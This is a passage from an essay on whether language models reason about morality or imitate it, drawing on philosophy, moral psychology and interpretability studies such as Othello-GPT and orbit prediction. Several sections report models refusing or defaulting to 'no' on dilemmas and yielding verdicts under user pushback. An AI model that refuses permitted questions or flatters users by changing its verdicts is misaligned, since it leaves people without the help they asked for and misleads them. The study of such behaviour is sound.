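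Pluralism makes the results harder to interpret. According to Wasson and colleagues, the *Nature* paper argues that a model serving many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. A model's verdict might therefore change because it is applying a different set, and testers need to hold the set fixed before they treat the change as a failure.

### The lookup table, the octopus and the parrot

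The suspicion behind the facsimile problem long predates language models. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as the people who made the list, but Block thought that all the intelligence it showed would be theirs. He knew nobody could build it, but he argued that if such a machine is even conceivable, intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on what the replies are.

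Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that exposure to the form of language doesn't by itself give access to meaning, which they understand as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts their thought experiment, in which a very clever octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the two. The octopus manages small talk well but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it has never observed, as when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

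In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that a model strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that the metaphor is about what the training lacks, which is the grounded and social relation to meaning that people have when they talk. The phrase is often taken to deny that models have any learned internal structure, which the paper calls a misreading.

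Both arguments depend on a particular theory of meaning. Some philosophers hold instead that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, or in the inferences it supports, and text contains plenty of both. The octopus also learned from an unusually narrow range of text. The web has plenty of advice about bears, so a model trained on it can give a usable answer without any experience of bears.

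Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their conclusion doesn't settle whether a system is morally competent, which depends on what affects its verdicts. A system might lack meaning in their sense and still condemn the brother because the sister now believes something false. Block's argument is more relevant because it distinguishes a system's output from the process that produces it. But it shows only that a system can produce sensible output without reasoning, not how often this happens.

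### Why moral text is easy to imitate

Moral writing usually records few of the steps that led to its conclusion, unlike a worked algebra problem, where each line has to follow from the one before. An advice columnist might hesitate for a day, imagine herself as the sister in a reader's letter and argue with her editor, but the column gives only her verdict and the reasons that present it best. A network trained on such columns has to infer the steps from the finished text.

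A model that imitates moral reasoning may also learn what reasons look like. In one experiment in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), researchers planted an earlier verdict in a model's conversation, with or without a moral rationale, and then had the user dispute it. Averaged over nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of a fairly confident objection by 3.1 percentage points compared with a bare verdict. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument, produced much of the same reduction. The actual argument helped more than the filler only for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment measured how firmly models hold a verdict, not how they reach one, but it suggests that the form of moral reasoning can have effects one would expect from its content.

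Moral vocabulary also reveals the verdict. Someone who writes "he betrayed me" has already judged him. Suppose half of all letters to a columnist end in condemnation, but 95% of those containing "betrayed" do. A program that sees the word can reduce its uncertainty about the verdict from 1 bit to 0.29 bits without learning anything about what happened. In arithmetic, by contrast, the question "What is 37 times 48?" contains no word that hints at the answer, 1,776. A network trained on moral text can therefore predict many verdicts by detecting judgments that the writer has already made.

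Mistakes are also harder to correct. *MOREBENCH* contrasts moral problems with math and code problems, which often have objectively correct answers. When there is a correct answer, a program can check for it and penalize a fluent but wrong solution during training. Moral answers are graded by a person or another model, and that grader may be using the same heuristic. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares using models as judges without trusted labels to having students mark each other's homework.

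This last problem is easy to exaggerate. Nearly everyone agrees about the man who cheats his sister, and developers can train on cases like his. They can also penalize a model for changing its verdict when only the wording changes, which doesn't require knowing the right verdict. But the cases graders agree on most tend to be those where a crude rule also gives the right verdict.

### Delphi and GPT-3

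In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave short moral verdicts on situations visitors typed in. The philosopher Colin Allen told the Carnegie Council that Delphi's developers had trained it on much narrower data than OpenAI's GPT-3, hoping for more appropriate answers to moral questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes the training data as five benchmarks of moral reasoning. Delphi was therefore a nearly pure case of learning morality by imitating verdicts.

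Visitors soon found phrasings that changed Delphi's answers. It rated genocide as acceptable if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The *New York Times* reported that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, Delphi's answer was that he should, but it changed to "should not" when he raised the number to 101. The happiness clause could pass for a utilitarian consideration, but no moral theory explains why saving one more person would make the killing wrong. The developers later added guards against racist and sexist verdicts, which may have amounted to adding more exceptions to rule A.

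In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) used a new prompting method to have GPT-3 classify commonsense cases from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. GPT-3 was more accurate than the average person. But its errors differed systematically from human errors, so they could easily write cases that it misclassified, or alter existing ones until its classification changed. On the website of their company, Imbue, they concluded that GPT-3's ethical reasoning is a different process from human ethical reasoning.

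That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because people make systematic errors too and a different pattern of errors doesn't reveal the process behind them. The finding does show that a model can score above the human average and still make mistakes no person would make. It is also four years old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found recent reasoning models much more robust to paraphrase than the older work suggests. However, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that such models' verdicts still depend on how a question is asked.

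### Copying a stronger model

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get its abilities cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, then evaluated them with crowd raters and standard benchmarks.

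The raters judged many of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmark tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and that the raters had missed the difference. Anyone who grades moral answers by how good they sound could make the same mistake, and has no factual benchmark to check them against.

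In January 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning written out by its larger R1 model, and their scores on competition mathematics rose sharply. So imitation can pass on ability, at least when the examples include the steps, a checker has filtered out wrong answers, and the smaller model already knows a lot of mathematics. Moral text often leaves out the steps and has no such checker. Gudibande and colleagues also fine-tuned weak base models on another model's answers, so we can infer less from their result about what a large model learns from predicting the whole web.

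### Which kind of generalization

Defenders of moral reasoning in models can rightly reply that no network literally stores Block's table. Even if a sensible conversation had only ten possible continuations at each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations after 100 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

A table of moral cases fails much sooner. The advice columnist's twenty yes-or-no facts made about a million combinations. Thirty facts would make about a billion, and ten million training verdicts would cover less than 1% of those. A model that does well on new combinations must be generalizing somehow.

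A model could still generalize badly. For example, a program might find the stored case with the most words in common and copy its verdict. It would have an answer for all billion combinations, and most would be right if similar wording usually goes with similar facts. But if the brother lies about a surprise party, the program may copy the verdict from the case about the money because its wording is closest. Rule A also generalizes to sentences nobody has written before. The skeptic is therefore claiming that models generalize by similarity of wording, and the disagreement is over how far that differs from morally relevant similarity.

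### Strong and weak facsimiles

The claim that models only imitate moral reasoning has a strong and a weak form. Henselmans and colleagues define the strong facsimile hypothesis, which predicts that a process that produces arguments only by matching surface patterns will fail once someone challenges an argument's individual steps. A weaker hypothesis is that imitation works in familiar kinds of dialogue, including challenge and defense, but fails elsewhere. A model can learn to imitate challenge and defense because the web contains millions of arguments in which people answer objections.

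| Test | Strong facsimile | Weak facsimile | Moral competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical questions about the model's own argument | defense collapses | defense holds | defense holds |
| A familiar dilemma turned into a task for an AI agent | verdict unreliable | verdict may change though the facts haven't | verdict stays the same |
| A new kind of wrong, described in reassuring words | wrong verdict, poor defense | wrong verdict, fluent defense | right verdict |

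The strong hypothesis looks false for current models, since the nine that Henselmans and colleagues questioned mostly defended their arguments well. The weak hypothesis has more support. The same researchers note that these models failed the coherence conditions Libert and colleagues set for AI agents, and they conclude that a model may be able to defend a verdict without being able to keep it stable.

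People still hold the weak hypothesis partly because it is harder to refute. Whenever a model passes a test, a skeptic can say that the test must have been familiar. Failures are ambiguous too, because people also misjudge unfamiliar situations. To make the hypothesis testable, a skeptic has to say beforehand which cases are unfamiliar and which wrong verdict the wording will produce. In the forged-signature case, for example, the skeptic would predict that the model approves of the donation because the clinic is licensed and the forms look complete, even though the son never signed in the story.

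## Third view: many partial rules, and a difference of degree

On the third view, training leaves a network with many partial rules, each covering some cases, and a verdict depends on which ones apply. Some of these rules respond to words, and others to facts such as what somebody intended or who got hurt. A model that approves of the donation with the forged signature may therefore still judge ordinary lies well, and may do so by responding to who deceived whom.

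| Partial rule | What it responds to | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn whatever someone calls a betrayal | a word | A man calls it a betrayal when his sister reports his fraud |
| Approve what people have signed for | a mention of a signature | Someone forged the signature |
| Condemn causing a false belief that costs someone money | facts about belief and loss | A poker player bluffs |

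Even the rule about false beliefs is partial, though it depends only on facts. So moral competence can vary in two ways: how closely a model's rules follow the facts that matter, and how many kinds of case those rules cover. Whether a model is reasoning or reproducing surface statistics then has no single answer for the whole model, or even for everything it writes about lying. Researchers have found collections of heuristics inside networks that do arithmetic, though arithmetic is much easier to analyze than moral judgment.

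### What the view predicts

The partial-rules view predicts that a model's competence will be uneven, whereas a compromise between the other two views would make the model half-competent at everything.

Suppose a model's rules conflict in 10% of cases and all favor the same verdict in the rest. If the model errs on 40% of the cases with a conflict and 2% of the others, its overall error rate is 5.8%, and 69% of its errors occur where the rules conflict. A model that was equally unreliable everywhere could have the same error rate, but only about 10% of its errors would occur in those cases. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy wouldn't distinguish between the two models.

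Success should also vary by topic. Novels, court reports and gossip are full of lies with unusual motives, so a crude rule about lying fails often during training. Unusual arrangements for consent to medical research come up much less often, so a crude rule about them could survive. Kilov and colleagues found that models compare well with people on some moral tests and badly on others, which is consistent with this view.

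Like the weak facsimile hypothesis, this view can explain any result afterward unless its holders make predictions beforehand. They would have to infer a model's rules from one set of cases and then predict which new cases it will get wrong. For example, if a model seems to approve of whatever people have signed, they should predict that it will give too little weight to a spoken agreement.

### People have partial rules too

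The best support for the view comes from human psychology. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes human moral judgment as the work of several psychological systems. Everyone agrees that people can reason about morality, so if they do it with a mixture of systems, finding a mixture inside a model wouldn't show that its moral reasoning is fake.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral reasoning rarely causes moral judgments. In his social intuitionist model, a quick intuition produces the verdict, and reasoning comes afterward, mostly when someone has to justify the verdict to other people. The person then reasons more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. The model allows people to reason their way to a verdict or change their minds in private reflection, but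 Haidt expected both to be less common.

He opens with a story about two siblings, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most people say at once that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will get hurt, although the story rules that out. Many finally say that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

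This resembles the skeptics' claim that a language model produces the verdict first and then whatever reasons usually go with it. But a fast intuition differs from a surface statistic in that it may be a response to the right facts, as when someone feels a flash of anger at a man who cheats his sister. Haidt counts a process as reasoning only if it has steps, at least some of them conscious. Moral competence as defined here doesn't require that, so a system could have good intuitions and be morally competent without doing any moral reasoning in his sense.

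Haidt also stressed that he was describing how people judge, not how they ought to. He cited evidence that following moral intuitions often leads to poor or even disastrous results in public policy. So comparing models with people can't show that intuition is good enough for either.

### How good is the evidence for dumbfounding?

The evidence for moral dumbfounding is weaker than its fame suggests. The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues pointed out that for years it came from a single study of 30 people that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. An interviewer argued against each reason a participant gave for condemning the siblings. The share who approved rose only from 20% to 32%, which seemed to leave 68% holding a judgment they couldn't support.

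Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the participants didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but 25 for the claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences.

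The researchers then interviewed 28 students in roughly the original way. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 heard a counterargument that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 agreed with a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, so by the usual standard they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said afterward that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those who could explain it said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

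In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and his co-authors accounted for each student's beliefs about harm and the moral standards they accepted. They estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero. These samples were also small, and all the students were taking psychology courses.

Later work found some dumbfounding, but less than 68%. In two of the studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reasons. Counting people who offered only unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong", raised the rates to 32% and 24%. So some people probably keep verdicts they can't defend. But if Royzman and colleagues are right about most of the others, those people based their verdicts on the likely harm, and the interview merely discouraged them from mentioning it. People would then look better than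 they do in Haidt's account, and the Julie and Mark case would be a poor excuse for a model whose verdicts don't depend on the facts.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Studies of professional philosophers provide firmer evidence of human inconsistency. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. Their larger follow-up study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees.

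Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other case, someone either pushes a hiker into its path (Push) or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path (Drop).

On average, participants rated diverting the boxcar in Switch as mildly good (3.2) when that case came first, but slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. They were also less likely to give Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first (24%) than when Push did (45%). Philosophy professors who specialized in ethics were no more consistent, with 26% rating their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

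The philosophers also failed what amounts to an invariance test. Participants had to choose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, and when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 32% did. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Half of all participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took much longer, but the effects didn't shrink.

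In the 2012 study, the order of cases also changed how many philosophers afterward endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The difference was 16 percentage points, but in 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference among philosophers.

The effects on particular cases are still large, and they are a strong argument for the third view. Nobody concludes from them that ethics professors only reproduce the surface statistics of ethics papers, so a model that fails an invariance test may also have some moral competence. The size of the effect also depended on the case, with order changing the average for Switch by a full point but the average for Push by only 0.3. One plausible explanation is that the rule against killing and the rule in favor of saving more people are almost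 evenly matched in Switch, so a small influence can change the judgment, whereas most people think pushing a hiker to his death is bad whatever they have just read.

### Learning virtue by practice

A much older argument draws on how people become good. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, a process usually called habituation. For example, a girl may share her toys because her father tells her to, and only later see why it matters that the other child has none.

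Aristotle considers the objection that anyone who does just things must already be just. He answers that a person can write something grammatical by luck, or because someone else told him what to write, without knowing grammar. Someone acts as a just person does only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does so from a settled character. This is close to the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, but Aristotle adds that a learner acquires competence through performance. If that is right, imitation may be an early stage of understanding rather than an alternative to it.

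Skeptics can quote Aristotle too. He says that beginners in a science can string its phrases together but do not yet know it, because the knowledge takes time to become part of them. He also compares people who say the right things while overcome by passion to actors.

The girl's practice also differs from a model's training. She acts, sees the other child cheer up, and may come to enjoy sharing. A network learning to predict text adjusts to what other people wrote about such scenes. Reinforcement learning is more like practice, but the reward usually depends on how a response looks to a rater, not on what happens to the people it affects. Habituation can also stall, and many adults follow rules of politeness without ever seeing their point. Aristotle's account makes it reasonable to think that imitation could lead to moral competence, but it is not evidence that this has happened in any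 particular model.

### Errors of another kind

Human inconsistency doesn't excuse a model's errors if those errors are of a different kind or much larger. Both seem to be true of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, the models tested in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas and nine cases that set self-interest against the common good. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, varied the wording of the questions and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

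People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger version of it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

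Omission bias is also a human failing, but the models had another bias that people barely shared, toward answering "no". For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help. On the Reddit dilemmas, such rewording changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

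The evidence suggests that the biases don't come from imitating human text. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version trained only to predict text and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Post-training seems to have added a crude rule, something like "when in doubt, say no". This fits the third view easily, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

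Other models may not share the omission bias. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o and o1-mini 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which is nearly the same as Switch. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, said yes 99.2% of the time. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4%, refused 33.1% of the time, and gave no clear answer in the rest. Its answers varied much more on the footbridge than on the lever, as one would expect if its rules conflicted much more there.

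### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) examines how models combine considerations. Nine models chose between two patients who needed the same kidney, in cases taken from earlier studies of people. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, and they also agreed when one patient was better off on every count. They often disagreed when the considerations conflicted.

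One experiment used eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 people in the original study generally favored the young, but some factors could outweigh age. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. These models seem to have had sensible rules about each trait but no sensible way to weigh the traits against each other.

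GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also changed their order of priority, putting drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they couldn't. In both cases they still preferred the young and light drinkers. This is about as close as a study of outputs can come to showing partial rules in conflict. Disagreement with the majority would be weaker evidence on its own, because the majority may be wrong about who should get a kidney.

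The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The comparison is a bit unfair because it sets many people against one model answering repeatedly, and a single person asked 60 times might also keep giving the same answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model does answer many people's questions. That is a good reason to worry about its uniformity, but it isn't evidence that the model judges each case less carefully.

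A better test offered the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly often in all kinds of cases, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. But hesitation isn't always a sign of moral insight. Hosseini, who led the study, said in Penn State's account of the research, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the decision.

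The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were to flip a coin. The models began to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of the problem may be the data, since a simple decision tree trained on the same examples predicted 64.4% of decisions, almost as many as the best of the four models (65.8%). A patient's age, drinking and number of dependents may not be enough to predict when a particular person will hesitate.

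## Evidence from games and planetary orbits

Researchers know the rules that generate board games and simulated orbits, so they can work out the true state behind any sequence and check whether a network tracks it. By contrast, when a model trained on people's kidney decisions flips a coin in the wrong case, researchers can't say which rule it failed to learn, because they don't know how those people decided. The networks trained on games and orbits learn by predicting what comes next, as language models do. If this training can produce a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that the network uses to predict, it should do so here, where the rules are few and exact.

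### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so its current color depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as D6, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible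 first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

The researchers used probes to test whether the network tracked the board. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction. Here the property was whether a given square was empty, black or white. The researchers kept the network fixed while they trained the probes, then tested the probes on positions not used in training. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

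That comparison matters because an untrained network scrambles its input without destroying it, and many squares are easy to guess. A probe can therefore get almost three-quarters of the squares right when the network has learned nothing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The useful number is

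share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's score has to be read against a floor and a ceiling. A score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but five-sixths of the way from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7. Garg re-examined four influential claims based on probes, including the one about Othello, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

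### Changing the board from inside

A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation, adjusted its activations until the probe indicated a different color for one disc, and let the calculation continue. If the network uses the board information to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board, even where they would be illegal in the real game.

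The researchers counted illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them as errors. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are the better test because a network that had only memorized which moves tend to follow which openings would have nothing stored for them.

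The researchers had to change the activations at several layers in a row, because when they changed only one, the next layer tended to restore the original disc using information from earlier in the calculation. Similarly, if altering a network's representation of a moral fact doesn't affect its verdict, later layers may have restored the original representation.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical analysis, accepts that these interventions show the network uses a learned representation to make predictions. It adds that calling this representation a world model doesn't by itself show that the network understands the game. That seems right, but moral competence as defined here depends only on the first claim.

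### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might itself compute the board from simpler information. A linear probe is less open to this objection because it only adds up weighted activations, but the linear probes that Li and colleagues tried were wrong about more than 20% of squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which determines the legal moves, rather than simply as black or white. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".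 The researchers could then flip a disc by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

So a failed probe may only mean that the researcher probed for the wrong concept. For example, a network that predicts moral text might track who has grounds for complaint. A linear probe for harm could then fail even though the network was tracking the morally important facts of the story.

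*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of the network, which is that it updates its internal representation of the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both methods. Training produced something like the mixture that the partial-rules view expects, even in a domain with one exact set of rules.

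The basic finding has held up in larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, the largest with about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text mostly made the models slightly worse at this.

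Yuan and Søgaard also mapped the activations of one model onto those of another and found similarities of up to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide, but it looks weaker, if anything, because two networks can resemble each other by having learned the same shortcut, and the comparison doesn't involve the true board. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage such models still predicted illegal moves in 27% to 38% of positions from random test games.

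### Learning something new about the same game

The interventions show what Othello-GPT uses for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what such a network relies on when it learns a new task in the same domain. If it has learned Othello in terms of board states, it should also generalize in terms of board states. Unlike the probes above, their "inductive bias probe" does not read the network's activations.

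The researchers first specify the world model they are testing for. In Othello, the state is the board, and every list of moves leads to exactly one board. They then give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so lists of moves that reach the same board share a label. They fine-tune the network on 100 labeled examples and record its predictions for other lists of moves. They repeat this with 100 different random labelings, starting from the original network each time.

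No single prediction counts as right or wrong, because the labels for unseen boards are arbitrary. The evidence comes from the pattern across all 100 runs, which has two parts:

- **Same state, same prediction.** If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should give them the same label in each run, whatever that label is.
- **Different state, different prediction.** If two lists lead to different boards, their labels should not keep matching from run to run.

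A network that labels every input 1 scores perfectly on the first measure but fails the second. The two measures complement each other, much as invariance and sensitivity tests do for moral verdicts.

The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843 on the same measures. The trained network's top predictions were almost always legal moves, but it showed no more tendency to generalize by boards than the untrained one.

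Vafa and colleagues then tested what the trained networks based their generalizations on. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling such pairs apart, compared with 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. A network trained to reconstruct the board often made errors that left the set of legal moves correct. It seems to have recovered as much of the board as it needed for the next move. An ideal predictor with full belief states would distinguish boards that share the same next moves, because they can lead to different moves later.

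This is consistent with the interventions, which tested the original task. Training on the game also helped with another task. In a separate experiment by Vafa and colleagues, networks learned to report which color had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The trained network clearly contained usable information about the board, but it didn't reliably use that information to generalize when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

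### Kepler or Newton

The same researchers ran a more striking version with planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Newton's law applies to the orbits and much else, including falling apples and tides.

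Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by these force predictions.

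The search produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁)), and three left out distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time, so the search didn't cause the errors.

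The network couldn't have inferred a planet's mass from its positions, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses don't change within an orbit, the network only had to learn how the force varied with distance, and it still failed. The researchers also gave three general-purpose models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data.

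#### The reply

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original setup made the law unnecessarily hard to find. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's map of space was still blurred (R² of about 0.86), which prevents it from calculating distances accurately.

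They made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points had similar representations from the start. They added random noise to the past positions during training because, without it, small errors accumulated when the network generated an orbit, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Finally, they limited the network to the last two positions.

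The third change is the important one. Over a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if the network can supply the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network that sees 100 positions has another option. It can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found that the networks did roughly what one would expect:

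| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A transformer can learn to represent Newtonian forces from positions alone, but Liu and colleagues built in several assumptions. Smooth space and tolerance for noise are fairly general. The limit to two positions is less general because it reflects the form of Newton's law, in which a planet's future motion depends on its present position and velocity, not its earlier history. The researchers knew to impose this limit because they already knew the law. They also simulated every planet around a sun of the same mass, which makes acceleration a fixed function of the planet's current position. It would be useful to know how well simple features of that position predict the force, which is the kind of baseline Garg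 recommends. Probes alone also don't show that the network uses the forces it represents.

The network with the long context also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have kept the one whose method was closer to Kepler's. This is a problem for the view that better prediction leads to the process behind the data. Defenders of the view can answer that an ellipse is also a true description of an orbit. But then the process has more than one correct description, and good prediction doesn't guarantee that a network learns the one that extends to new problems.

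### An opponent who plays only legal moves

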